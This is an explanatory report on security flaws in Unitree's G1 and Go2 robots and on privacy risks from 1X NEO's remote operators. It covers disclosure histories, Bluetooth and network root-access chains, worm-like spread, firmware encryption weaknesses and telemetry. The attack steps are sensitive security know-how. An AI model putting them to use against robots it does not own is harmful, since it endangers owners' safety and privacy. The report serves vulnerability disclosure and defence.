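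AHA! estimated the severity of its entry at 7.3 out of 10, which probably understates the danger. It assumed that the attacker had already logged in, though it calls this "somewhat misleading" because the login was so easy to pass. It also assumed that the attack could not put the robot out of action, but Makris and Finisterre's simplest demonstration restarted it. Without these two assumptions, the same formula gives 8.8.

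### Unitree's first response

Makris and Finisterre published a log of their attempts to report the flaw. Finisterre first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, and the company quickly raised the possibility of a bounty programme, which would pay researchers for reporting flaws. At the end of May, Unitree created an email address for security reports. It declined to meet for a demonstration or to lend the researchers a robot. In June it asked for more time, and around then advertised for security staff.

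On 20 July Unitree acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities, but wrote that repairs would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". It also mentioned a future website for reporting flaws. The researchers heard nothing after 25 July and published eight weeks later.

This account of the dispute comes from only one side. Makris and Finisterre conclude that Unitree gave them no acknowledgement and no timetable, but their own log contains an acknowledgement and a rough, discouraging estimate. The log also does not record when they gave Unitree the full technical details, and part of the exchange was about the terms for doing so. However, Unitree could have known about the shared key without their report, because Makris had made it public in July. The key still worked in late September.

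Unitree replied on LinkedIn on 29 September that it had immediately started work on the concerns users had raised, had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would distribute them soon. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent*, the company also said that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only after the user authorises it. It promised to manage permissions better "to address misunderstandings", in Pandaily's words.

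The point about working offline applied to a separate complaint, that the robots sent telemetry to servers in China without telling their owners. Working offline does not protect against UniPwn, which needs only Bluetooth. On 7 October AHA! recorded that recent updates did not repair the flaw. Unitree had promised the updates for the "near future", so this did not prove its statement false. But owners were still exposed, and the full method of attack was public.

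Owners could do little in the meantime. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to switch off Bluetooth. He added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which suggests that Unitree gave owners no ordinary way to switch Bluetooth off. Makris was particularly worried about the Nottinghamshire police in Britain, who were testing a Go2. He had tried to warn them before publication but received no answer.

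### A better reception

Five weeks after UniPwn, Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai, bought a Go2 and found a way to run their own code on it as root. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a very different experience with the company. Laflamme wrote to the new security address on 29 October 2025, and Unitree replied the next day, asking him to repeat the attack on newer firmware. By 18 November, Unitree had reproduced both of the flaws he reported. The next day it opened its Security Response Center, the reporting website it had mentioned in July.

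The process still had faults. The researchers had shared a confidential draft of the report only with Unitree, but in early November someone passed it on and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X. Laflamme believes the person who posted it made an honest mistake, but that person should never have had the link to the draft. He also thought Unitree needed more security staff, but he wrote that the company was "clearly working to rebuild trust" after UniPwn and that its staff always responded promptly.

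Unitree released Go2 firmware 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 to repair one of the flaws, which let someone alter the action programs stored by the phone app so that the robot ran hostile code. The other flaw let a program on the same network send code to the robot through its internal messages without a login. Unitree had already hidden those messages in newer consumer firmware, but Laflamme expected them to stay open on the EDU version. EDU robots are for universities and developers, who need access to the internal systems to write their own software, so Unitree cannot simply close every internal channel on these models and has to find a way to open them only to the owner.

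### UniBLEed: the route through the network

On 27 August 2026, after about three months' work, Laflamme published two ways he had found to gain root access to the G1 EDU, under the name UniBLEed.

To use the network route, CVE-2026-76639, an attacker must connect to the G1, which they can do by Ethernet cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi access point, according to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026). The route combines several mistakes listed in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. The robot passed messages from the network to its internal middleware without a login, and it kept a secret key in a file that every program on the robot could read.

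The remaining mistake was in the G1's chatbot, which accepts files as background knowledge. The chatbot service hardly checked file names, which can include a path to another folder, so a sender could place a file outside the chatbot's own folder. This flaw is known as path traversal. One reachable folder belonged to a service that runs the scripts in it with root privileges, without checking them.

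A chatbot needs reference material and developers need a way to run scripts, but connecting these functions without a boundary between them created the danger. If the chatbot could have written only to its own folder, a badly chosen file name would have caused nothing worse than an error message.

### UniBLEed: the route through Bluetooth and the cloud

A stranger within radio range can start the Bluetooth attack, CVE-2026-76640. By this time the shared key from UniPwn no longer worked on the G1 EDU, because each robot had its own key. The change may have come with firmware 1.4.5, the earliest version that Хакер lists as vulnerable to UniBLEed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* lists the G1 as vulnerable to UniPwn up to version 1.4.4.

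In the new design, a nearby phone could request the robot's per-device key without pairing, the usual Bluetooth step in which two devices agree to trust each other, but the robot returned only an encrypted copy. The owner's app forwarded that copy to Unitree's servers, which decrypted it with a private key kept there and sent back the usable key. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that this arrangement "in theory, is safe".

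It failed because the cloud did not check whether the account holder owned the robot. An attacker could collect the encrypted copy from a stranger's G1, send it to the cloud from a free Unitree account and receive the key. The encryption was sound, and Laflamme did not need to break it.

The per-device key still gave some protection, because the attacker had to be within Bluetooth range of each robot and request its key separately. This limits a criminal working from another country but hardly slows down someone in a laboratory full of G1s. The same key also helped unlock the WebRTC channel that the robot uses for live connections.

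With the key, Laflamme could log in over Bluetooth and reach the Wi-Fi settings, where a mistake let him make the robot join a hotspot he controlled. He then used a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program accepts more text than it has reserved space for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. By choosing the excess text, he could make the program run a command as root. The G1 loads this program at unpredictable memory addresses, a protection that Boston Dynamics also uses in Spot. Laflamme got around it by using the network flaw to find the program's location in memory.

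The Bluetooth attack he demonstrated therefore used part of the network route, which itself works without Bluetooth. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth route a severity score of 7.7 and rates it as complex to carry out. The network route scores 8.7.

Some descriptions of UniBLEed claim more than the evidence supports. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes an attacker who needs no credentials, but the demonstrated attack required a free Unitree account. Laflamme's title refers to "any" G1, while the CVE records cover the G1 EDU with firmware up to 1.5.2. The Hacker News notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect Unitree's other robots.

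Laflamme said an intruder with root access could watch and listen through the robot, switch off its collision detection, or replace its AI models. He said the G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to injure a child it walked into. He does not appear to have tested this scenario, but root access to the movement computer would make it possible.

### The mistake that came back

Unitree had replaced the shared key and the fixed word on the G1 EDU, but text entered as Wi-Fi settings could still act as instructions to the robot. In 2025 the set-up program inserted the user's text into a system command. In 2026 a fallback branch of the set-up script copied the user's text into a configuration file without neutralising special characters, so the text could add its own settings. The later flaw did less harm by itself because it moved the robot to another network but didn't give root access.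 Laflamme needed the buffer overflow for that, whereas in UniPwn the injected text ran directly as root.

Unitree seems to have repaired the reported flaws without searching the rest of the set-up code for the same kind of mistake. AHA!'s 2025 remark about the two scripts had already shown that the mistake was in more than one place. The flaw involving the chatbot's file names was similar, since the robot trusted outside text to determine where a file went.

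Researchers had already reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud management services before Laflamme discovered the missing ownership check in May 2026. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented the earlier flaw, which let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, at the December 2025 congress of CCC, a German hackers' association.

### From one robot to the next

A flaw is "wormable" if an infected machine can use it to infect others without human help. Both takeovers are wormable because a Unitree robot has the Bluetooth radio needed to attack other robots nearby. Unlike an infected computer, a robot can also move itself closer to its next target. AHA! imagined an attacker who takes over one robot and walks it towards others, infecting each as it comes into range.

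Makris and Finisterre described how UniPwn could spread but did not report testing whether it does. Laflamme tested UniBLEed on two G1s in one room, and the infection passed from one to the other. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), an issue of a trade newsletter, states that the infection could keep spreading between robots "indefinitely", but Laflamme's test does not show this.

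An outbreak grows only if each infected robot infects more than one other on average. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of ten vulnerable ones. If the attack works on one in 20, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. If it works on half of them, the average is 5 and the outbreak grows quickly. A test with two robots can show that infection is possible, but not how many vulnerable robots an infected one would meet or how often the attack would work. A warehouse with dozens of G1s, an example that Paganini raises, would be far more dangerous than a town with one robot on every tenth street.

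A UniPwn worm would have carried the shared key with it and needed no internet connection, so Unitree could have stopped it only by updating the robots. A UniBLEed worm would have had to get a new key from Unitree's cloud for each victim, so the company could have stopped it in one place. Laflamme said the cloud repair broke the attack chain he had demonstrated.

### Repairs and who has checked them

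Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, about two months after the report and before Laflamme published, and owners did not have to install anything. Mistakes in the robot's own software take longer to fix, because the company has to write and test new firmware and then get it onto each robot. When UniBLEed appeared on 27 August, owners had no confirmed fix to install.

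Laflamme writes in Modern Robotics & A.I. that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. But a day later, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws but had not said which public firmware contained them.

| Repair | What Unitree did | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Said on 29 September 2025 that most fixes were complete | AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates did not repair it; later research shows a per-device key on the G1 EDU |
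| Go2 action programs | Released firmware 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 | None reported; Laflamme relied on Unitree's account |
| Ownership check in the cloud | Added it in July 2026 | Laflamme says it breaks his Bluetooth attack |
| UniBLEed flaws on the robot | Released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026 | None reported; Laflamme has not tested it |

The cloud repair is the best supported of these, but the evidence comes from the person who found the flaw, and no second researcher appears to have repeated the check. The evidence for the UniPwn repair is indirect. Laflamme needed a per-device key to log in to the G1 EDU, which implies that the old shared key had stopped working on that robot. This doesn't show whether the shared key still works on the H1, B2 or Go2.

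Some people would still have access even if the ownership check worked perfectly. An attacker who obtained a robot's key before July can still use it, and so can someone whose account is linked to the robot, perhaps a former employee or a previous owner who sold the robot without unlinking it. Unitree could shut out holders of old keys by issuing new ones, but the reports do not mention that it has. The cloud repair also does not close the network route, so a G1 EDU with firmware 1.5.2 remains open to anyone who can connect to it by cable or Wi-Fi.

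### Bounties and the state of relations

Reports differ on how much Unitree paid for UniBLEed. Laflamme's timeline, which Paganini quotes, records that Unitree paid $5,000 on 6 August 2026, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the network route. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. gave a total of $6,700 without a breakdown. The timeline is the better source for these two flaws, and the extra $1,700 may be a later payment or a reward for different work. Unitree paid more for the Bluetooth route despite its lower severity score, perhaps because that attack needs no existing connection to the robot.

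Laflamme described working with Unitree on UniBLEed as close to ideal, according to Paganini. He had just received a bounty, which gave him a reason to be polite, but he had praised the company's security team in similar terms in February, before this payment. The timeline also supports his account. When Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn in 2025, four months after first contacting Unitree, the company had still not repaired it. In 2026 Unitree took about three months to verify a complicated report, fix the most dangerous part of the problem and pay the bounty.

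After UniPwn, Makris announced that he would publish any further flaws in Unitree's robots without telling the company first. He did so in February 2026 with a hard-coded key in the encryption of Unitree's firmware updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* records that nobody tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility". The company had no chance to prepare a repair before attackers could read about the flaw.

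## Unitree: encrypted files and data sent to the maker

Unitree also protected the G1's start-up files with a shared key, which Mayoral-Vilches recovered while auditing the robot for Alias Robotics. His audit, dated 19 September 2025, one day before UniPwn became public, also recorded what the G1 sent to Unitree's servers. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter companion paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), summarised the audit, added the Bluetooth flaw behind UniPwn and qualified the audit's most alarming claim.

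### How the audit worked

Mayoral-Vilches took the robot apart, copied its complete file system and studied the programs without running them. He then monitored the robot's services and network connections while it was running. He refers to "our own robot" but doesn't say how many he examined. The companion paper reports that the researchers confirmed the shared key on "multiple G1 units" but doesn't give a number either.

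The network recordings probably come from a single robot. They are good evidence of what that G1 did in September 2025, but a G1 with different firmware or set up in another country might behave differently. The robot's settings list one server address for China and another for the rest of the world.

### Two layers of encryption

The encrypted files configure the G1's master service, a program that supervises the robot's other programs. They specify which programs to start, in what order, and which never to start. Mayoral-Vilches calls the file format FMX, after the letters at the beginning of each file. Unitree first scrambles the file's text with a method tied to the individual robot, then encrypts the result with a standard cipher and adds a short header.

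The outer layer of encryption uses Blowfish, a standard cipher that works on eight bytes at a time. Unitree used a 128-bit key, and a computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. But Unitree stored the key on the robot and used the same one in every G1.

The two papers differ on how the researchers obtained the key, though in both accounts its length did not protect it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that they extracted it from the master service by following the names that Unitree's programmers had left in the code. The audit describes a program that tried likely patterns and found the key in under 0.02 seconds.

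The inner layer uses a linear congruential generator, a simple formula that turns one number into the next:

X_{n+1} = (A · X_n + C) mod 2³²

A and C are fixed numbers, and "mod 2³²" keeps only the remainder after division by 2³². The starting number, or seed, depends on the robot's identifiers, such as its device code and the serial number of its processor. At each step the program takes eight bits of X, called K_i, and combines them with one byte of the file:

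scrambled byte = original byte ⊕ K_i ⊕ f(i)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated, so the robot can unscramble the file by running the same steps again. The term f(i) is a further change that Mayoral-Vilches could not identify. He also could not work out how the robot turns its identifiers into the seed, despite more than 500 attempts. He could not watch the master service with a debugger either, because the program attaches to its own process as a debugger would, which blocks any other debugger from attaching.

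The researchers therefore removed the outer layer completely but only partly understood the inner one. The audit counts this as a success for Unitree's design, but the companion paper calls the inner layer "predictable" because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values. At a million guesses a second, a computer could try them all in 72 minutes. The researchers did not run this search, and it would not have worked without the missing f(i). The files are still protected mainly because nobody has published the rest of the method.

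### Why hiding the method is weak protection

Relying on a secret encryption method violates Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Replacing a leaked method is much harder than replacing a leaked key, because every robot needs new software. A secret method also doesn't get the outside scrutiny that standard ciphers receive. And a method used in a robot isn't really secret, because every customer receives a program that carries it out and can study that program indefinitely.

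Unitree's outer layer, by contrast, uses a public cipher, as the principle recommends. Its fault is that every G1 shares the same key. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoid robots from 2023 to 2025, according to its prospectus, as cited in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That total includes other models, so fewer G1s share the key.

Hiding the method slowed the researchers and might deter a casual copier, but it was less effective at hiding the information itself. Mayoral-Vilches reconstructed the master service's settings, including the names of its programs and the order in which they start, from the program's code and from log files that listed the services in plain text. He did not have to break the inner layer to do this, though his version may contain mistakes.

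The FMX files named in the audit contain only Unitree's start-up settings, although the audit says that Unitree's security protects both the company's intellectual property and its users' data. Neither paper reports that FMX protected an owner's recordings, maps or conversations. FMX did not protect the programs, since Mayoral-Vilches could read the master service directly from the copied file system.

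Unitree encrypted its software updates separately, and relying on secrecy had worse consequences there. The same key encrypts and decrypts the update files, and the robot's own update program contains the numbers needed to calculate it. AHA! explains that anyone who extracts these numbers can read Unitree's software and package altered software that the robot will accept. Each file carries a checksum, which reveals accidental damage, but a forger can calculate a new one. AHA! recommends adding a digital signature, which would prevent such forgery.

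Unitree had no signature check like Spot's, so a single leaked secret exposed its software to copying and its robots to takeover. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. AHA! knew of no public method for getting a false update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge, so an attacker would still need some other way in, such as root access.

### What left the robot

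Within five seconds of starting, the G1 in the audit connected to two servers and kept the connections open. One program reported the robot's condition and another handled updates. Both encrypted their traffic with TLS, so someone watching the network could see that data was flowing but could not read it. Mayoral-Vilches therefore recorded the messages inside the robot, just before the programs encrypted them.

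The ten-minute recording from 9 September 2025 contained reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each, which the robot was set to send every 300 seconds. They held battery voltages, temperatures and charge, the body's tilt and heading, the joint motors' positions and temperatures, a list of running programs, and the computer's load.

In the audit's abstract, Mayoral-Vilches claims much more: that the G1 transmitted "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data". The body of the paper supports only part of this. He found more than 40 data streams circulating inside the robot, including sound, video and LiDAR readings, and a software library that can send video to Amazon's cloud. He did not capture any sound or pictures leaving the robot. In the companion paper, he and his colleagues concede that their limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm" these channels.

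| Data | Where the researchers found it | Captured on its way to a server |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, body tilt, joint motors | Reports to Unitree | Yes |
| Running programs, computer load | Reports to Unitree | Yes |
| Sound from the microphones | Stream inside the robot | No |
| Camera video | Stream inside the robot; library for cloud video | No |
| LiDAR readings and location | Streams inside the robot | No |
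| Conversations with the chatbot | Connection to a separate server | Connection seen, contents not captured |

The amount of data also makes constant video unlikely. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other. The larger figure averages 2.5 kilobits a second. A poor-quality video stream of 300 kilobits a second would send that ten-minute total in five seconds. Text or short pieces of compressed sound would fit within the total, so they remain possible.

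Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits a second for the same connection. At that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, roughly 400 times the amount recorded. The rate may be that of a brief burst. Two or three reports of 4.5 kilobytes account for less than a tenth of the recorded amount, and the audit does not explain the rest.

If speech leaves the robot, it most likely does so through the chatbot. The chatbot program connects to its own server, and a chatbot that gets its answers from the cloud has to send the user's words there in some form. The companion paper reports that this program does not check the server's certificate. Someone able to intercept the traffic could therefore pose as the server, putting conversations at risk from strangers as well as from Unitree.

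The G1 could spy on a room with its depth camera, LiDAR and four microphones. These sensors are listed in Unitree's own materials, as summarised in *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a page by the Czech university institute CIIRC. The audit compares deploying the robot to installing "a foreign intelligence collection platform". Battery and motor readings do not justify that comparison, because they could show when a laboratory was using its robot, and roughly how, but not what anyone in the room said.

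### Unitree's answer

In its statement of 29 September 2025, Unitree responded to the telemetry complaint by saying that once a customer has put a robot online, it may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company added that it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation.

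Most of the data Mayoral-Vilches captured could count as "health status" if the term includes every joint's position and a list of running programs. The two sides disagree more clearly about where the data goes. He places both servers in China's network infrastructure but does not explain how he located them. Unitree named Singapore but offered no evidence that an outsider could check. The separate addresses in the robot's settings are consistent with Unitree's description but do not show where the servers are.

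Unitree and Mayoral-Vilches also disagree about what counts as consent. Unitree treats putting the robot online as authorisation. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice that the robot was sending reports, no request for agreement and no setting to stop them. His objection is stronger, because an owner who connects a G1 to use its chatbot or install an update has not obviously agreed to a report every five minutes.

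He went too far in writing that he found no evidence of privacy policies, at least for the company as a whole. Unitree publishes one for an app, covering such things as usage records and the time and place of shared photographs, and another for the four-legged Go2. It is unclear whether either covers the data a G1 sends. The Go2 policy is also hard to reconcile with the September promise, because it lists circumstances in which Unitree will collect personal information without permission, including matters of national security. Companies often reserve such legal exceptions, and the clause does not show that Unitree has ever used this one.

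Other robots also send telemetry to their makers. Boston Dynamics' Spot reports its serial number, hours of use, distance walked and number of falls, among other things. Boston Dynamics publishes the list and lets owners of the Enterprise version, but not the Explorer version, switch the reports off. Owners of Unitree's G1 had no comparable choice in 2025. If an owner stopped one of the reporting programs, the master service restarted it, and because the settings were encrypted, the server address was hard to change.

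Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to block the connections with a firewall and to keep the robot on a separate network. Owners can do this without Unitree's cooperation, but the update program uses the same servers, so blocking them will probably also stop security fixes from reaching the robot.

### The maker as a possible intruder

The update connection gives Unitree more power than the reports do, because Unitree can use it to install software on the robot. The owner has to trust both Unitree's intentions and its ability to keep others out of its systems.

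The Go1, an older four-legged Unitree robot, shows how the second kind of trust can fail. It contained a tunnel, a connection through an outside company's cloud service that gave access to the robot from the internet. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that Makris had found it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the tunnel intentional.

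In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called the Go1's security problem a vulnerability. It said hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the tunnel service and used it to control customers' robots and watch their video. It also said it had stopped selling the Go1 about two years earlier and that later models never used the tunnel.

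None of this establishes what Unitree intended, but the company concedes in its defence that one management key could give high-level access to customers' robots. Even if Unitree built this access for maintenance, that does little to help an owner whose video a stranger is watching. Boston Dynamics also keeps access to its robots, but customers know about it and can block the port.

The audit does not report a tunnel of this kind in the G1. Suspicion of Unitree has still grown, and US authorities have since put the company on national security lists, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*.

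### A good grade from a critic

Although the audit warns of spying, Mayoral-Vilches rated the security of Unitree's G1 B+ in his detailed assessment and "Grade B" in his conclusion. The companion paper calls the robot's architecture "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics".

Some of the praise rests on his tests. He failed to break the inner layer of FMX, and the block on debuggers worked. The robot also ran a password set-up step at every start, which he took as a sign that it does not depend on one fixed password.

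The grade is harder to interpret because he doesn't explain how he scored it. Both papers include a comparison in which the G1 beats the "industry average" on five features, but neither names the robots included in that average. The G1 gets a tick for having no hard-coded secrets, one of the five features, although a hard-coded key is among the main findings of both papers.

Alias Robotics sells robot security, and its espionage language goes beyond the recorded data, which is a reason for caution. Its praise is more believable, because a security company has little to gain from complimenting a robot maker. Still, a stranger with a Bluetooth radio could take over the robot it praised. The grade seems to reward the number of protective layers more than their effect on an attacker.

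### Whose secrets did Unitree protect better?

The G1 suggests that makers may protect their own code better than they protect their customers. Unitree put two layers of encryption around a list of start-up programs and took steps to stop outsiders from studying the master service. In the same period, only a fixed word and a shared key kept strangers from controlling the robot over Bluetooth. Sound and video moved through the robot's internal network unencrypted, and the companion paper warns that anyone on the local network could intercept them. The encrypted settings also made it harder for owners to turn off the telemetry.

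But Unitree did not protect its own secrets well either. Makers usually remove function names from a program before shipping it, because the names help outsiders understand the code. Unitree left 12,847 of them in the master service, and according to the companion paper, they led the researchers to the key. The update encryption failed in much the same way.

Mayoral-Vilches also ran his company's AI security agent on the G1 to look for weaknesses in Unitree's cloud. The agent found a private key, used to log in to Unitree's servers, in a file that every program on the robot could read. The servers rejected an anonymous login. The researchers prepared a second attempt using the robot's own credentials but did not make it, for ethical reasons, so the audit's warning of "complete system compromise" remains untested. They reported their findings to Unitree before publishing. In 2026 Laflamme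 also found a secret key on the G1 EDU that every program could read, though it may not have been the same key.

The suspicion is therefore only partly right. Unitree worked harder to hide its settings than to keep strangers out, but the extra effort did not succeed because in both places the company gave every robot the same secret and trusted that nobody would look for it. Neither paper describes how the G1 stores its model weights, which a rival would probably want far more than a list of start-up programs.

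## 1X NEO: remote operators in the home

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, is building a humanoid home robot called NEO, which is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. When NEO can't do a chore, a 1X employee can look through its cameras and move its hands remotely. Unlike the design mistakes that let strangers into Unitree's robots, this access is intentional, and the owner agrees to it, so it is not a takeover. But an intruder could use the same route into the home without finding any flaw in the robot's software.

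### Why NEO needs people

NEO works autonomously by default, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. For chores it doesn't know, owners can schedule "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee guides the robot. Early trials suggested that many chores would need Expert Mode. Fortune (2026) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it around its launch in October 2025. Even with a person in control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

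Homes are cluttered and no two are alike, which makes them harder for robots than factories. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) wrote that he had yet to see a humanoid robot complete a household chore from start to finish. He advised 1X to sell NEO openly as a body for remote workers.

The technology has improved since then. In January 2026, 1X announced a "World Model" meant to let NEO attempt tasks it has never seen (1X, 2026). The robot generates a short video of how the task should look and converts it into movements. SMARTmania reports that NEO still had trouble pouring and drawing, and that it needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. In September, Figure, a rival, reported that its robots had completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory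 pilots and home trials*. Makers will probably need remote operators for some time.

1X also uses the operators' sessions to improve NEO's AI model, which is meant to replace them. Data from real homes is especially valuable because every home is arranged differently, so the company has a reason besides doing chores to want access to homes.

### From request to disconnection

The owner books a session in the phone app and lists the chores, as Fortune (2025) describes. According to SMARTmania, the owner must also let the operator in, by voice or on the phone. Rings of light where NEO's ears would be then stay a different colour for as long as the operator is connected.

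The operator, an employee in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at roughly adult eye height. The operator views the picture in a virtual reality headset and steers the robot with two hand controllers. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies the headset as a Quest 3, a consumer model, and notes that it gives the operator little sense of whether an object is soft or fragile. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to keep the robot out of places the owner has marked off-limits.

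When the chores are done, the operator disconnects and the rings should return to their usual colour. 1X does not appear to have said publicly whether the robot closes the connection itself when the booked time runs out, how quickly an owner can end a session early, or what NEO does if the internet fails while it is holding a glass.

### Where each safeguard would have to work

1X also doesn't appear to have published how its safeguards work internally, so the rest of this part is reasoning except where it cites a source. It covers both an operator who abuses a valid login and an outsider who has stolen one.

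A check in the operator's software does little to stop either of them, because whoever controls the operator's computer may be able to alter that software. A check in 1X's cloud can stop both, unless they can also change the cloud's records. A check that runs on the robot can keep working even after someone breaks into the cloud, although 1X could still remove it with a software update.

The owner's approval is the most important safeguard because it also controls access to the robot. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can block any remote control they have not approved. If the app only sends the approval to the cloud, someone with enough access to the cloud could forge one. In a stronger design, the owner's phone would sign each approval with a key that never leaves the phone, and the robot would check the signature before accepting an operator. Spoken approval has the advantage of reaching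 the robot directly, but unless NEO can recognise its owner's voice, a visitor could approve an operator.

Time windows limit how long a stolen login is useful. The robot would have to enforce them with its own clock, since an intruder in the cloud could extend a booking stored there. The cloud also has to tie each operator to their assigned session, so that a stolen login reaches only one home. Otherwise it could reach every home with an open session, which would average about 119 homes if 10,000 owners each booked two of the week's 168 hours. Boston Dynamics similarly limits its technicians with short-lived certificates that each work on one robot.

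The Robot Report hints at how the no-go zones are designed, describing them and the blurring as features "embedded in the robot", which is the right place for both. NEO's movement software would have to block any step into a marked room, whoever gave the command, and only the owner should be able to change the map. A no-go zone keeps NEO out of a bedroom, but the robot's cameras can still see in through an open door. Another drawback, which SMARTmania notes, is that NEO can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

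Blurring protects people only if it happens before the video leaves the robot. If the operator's headset does the blurring, the clear video has already reached the operator's computer, where a dishonest employee could copy it. If the cloud does it, anyone who breaks into the cloud may get the clear version. The software also has to find the person in every frame. NEO's cameras take 90 frames a second, or 5,400 a minute. If the robot sent them all, software that missed a person in one frame out of a thousand would let through about five clear pictures a minute. Blurring people also leaves the rest of the home visible, including the letters on the table in SMARTmania's example.

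The robot should change the colour of its ear lights whenever it accepts remote commands or sends live video, and no command should be able to override this. If the operator's software switches the lights on instead, altered software could leave them off. Someone with root access might still control the lights, unless 1X has wired them so that software cannot. The lights also help only when someone is there to see them, and 1X advertises that owners can come back to a cleaner home. A message to the owner's phone at the start and end of each session, with a record the owner can read later, would cover sessions that take place when nobody is home.

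Vetting is the only safeguard that a computer can't enforce. The blog Boxmining, a weak source, lists vetted employees based in the US among 1X's measures, but details of the vetting do not appear to be public. Background checks may keep out some dishonest applicants, but they don't help once someone has stolen an honest operator's password. To guard against stolen passwords, 1X would need logins that require a physical key, headsets that work only on its premises, and someone to review the session logs. Vetting also gets harder as the fleet grows. The 10,000 owners in the example would need 20,000 hours of operators' time a week, or 500 full-time operators.

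### The owner's login

Owners can also control NEO themselves from anywhere in the world with the app and a VR headset, and can monitor it through the app. Someone with an owner's password might therefore get the same access as an operator, without having to wait for a booked session. They might also be able to approve sessions and delete no-go zones. 1X's vetting and monitoring of its staff would not protect against this. The intruder could be a hacker or a former partner who still knows the password.

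1X could reduce the risk by requiring each new phone to connect to NEO inside the home before it can control the robot remotely. The company does not appear to have said whether it does this.

Anyone who takes over NEO can act inside the home as well as see into it. The robot can carry 25 kg and should be able to open the door for guests from the first day, according to The Robot Report, so a burglar with the right login might be able to use it to get in. Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, says that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR. Such limits would restrain a hostile operator only if they also applied during remote control.

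### Recordings and the "social contract"

The safeguards for live sessions do not cover what happens to the recordings afterwards. SMARTmania describes a case involving iRobot, the maker of Roomba robot vacuums. In 2020, test versions of one model photographed the homes of people who had agreed to help train its AI. Contract workers in Venezuela could see the pictures without breaking into any system, because their job was to label them. Some of them shared images in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the labelling company both said that the sharing broke their contracts.

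Børnich has been frank about wanting owners' data. He told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so "because you’re okay with that social contract", and added, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better". He compared 1X to a big sister who helps, not a Big Brother who watches, and said that owners can decide how much they want to trade for a more useful robot. These remarks concern 1X's own use of the data and don't address what would happen if someone stole it.

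1X's published FAQ is more reassuring than its chief executive's statements. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X as promising not to sell the data or build profiles from it, and to let owners opt out of helping to improve NEO. SMARTmania adds that the robot sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers while working autonomously, but that the servers are not supposed to store it.

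A remote operator who cleans the kitchen sees it even if the owner has opted out of letting 1X train on the video. Owners can also refuse operators, but their $20,000 robot can then do only basic chores, which puts pressure on them to agree. Even so, 1X asks before each session, whereas Unitree treated connecting a G1 to the internet as permission to send telemetry.

Consent is also difficult to withdraw. Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, that is "virtually impossible to completely unwind", said Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer whom TechRadar interviewed. She also warned that courts and police may demand recordings that owners thought were private, and that intruders may steal them. 1X can't lose or hand over recordings it no longer has, so a short storage period would protect owners better than a promise about how the company uses the files.

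### What 1X has put in writing

The legal documents from NEO's launch contain little about this. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, deals mainly with the company's website. It covers contact details, payments and cookies but does not mention the robot's cameras, video from homes or remote operators. Its only security promise is that the company takes "steps" to protect information, and it warns that no system is completely secure.

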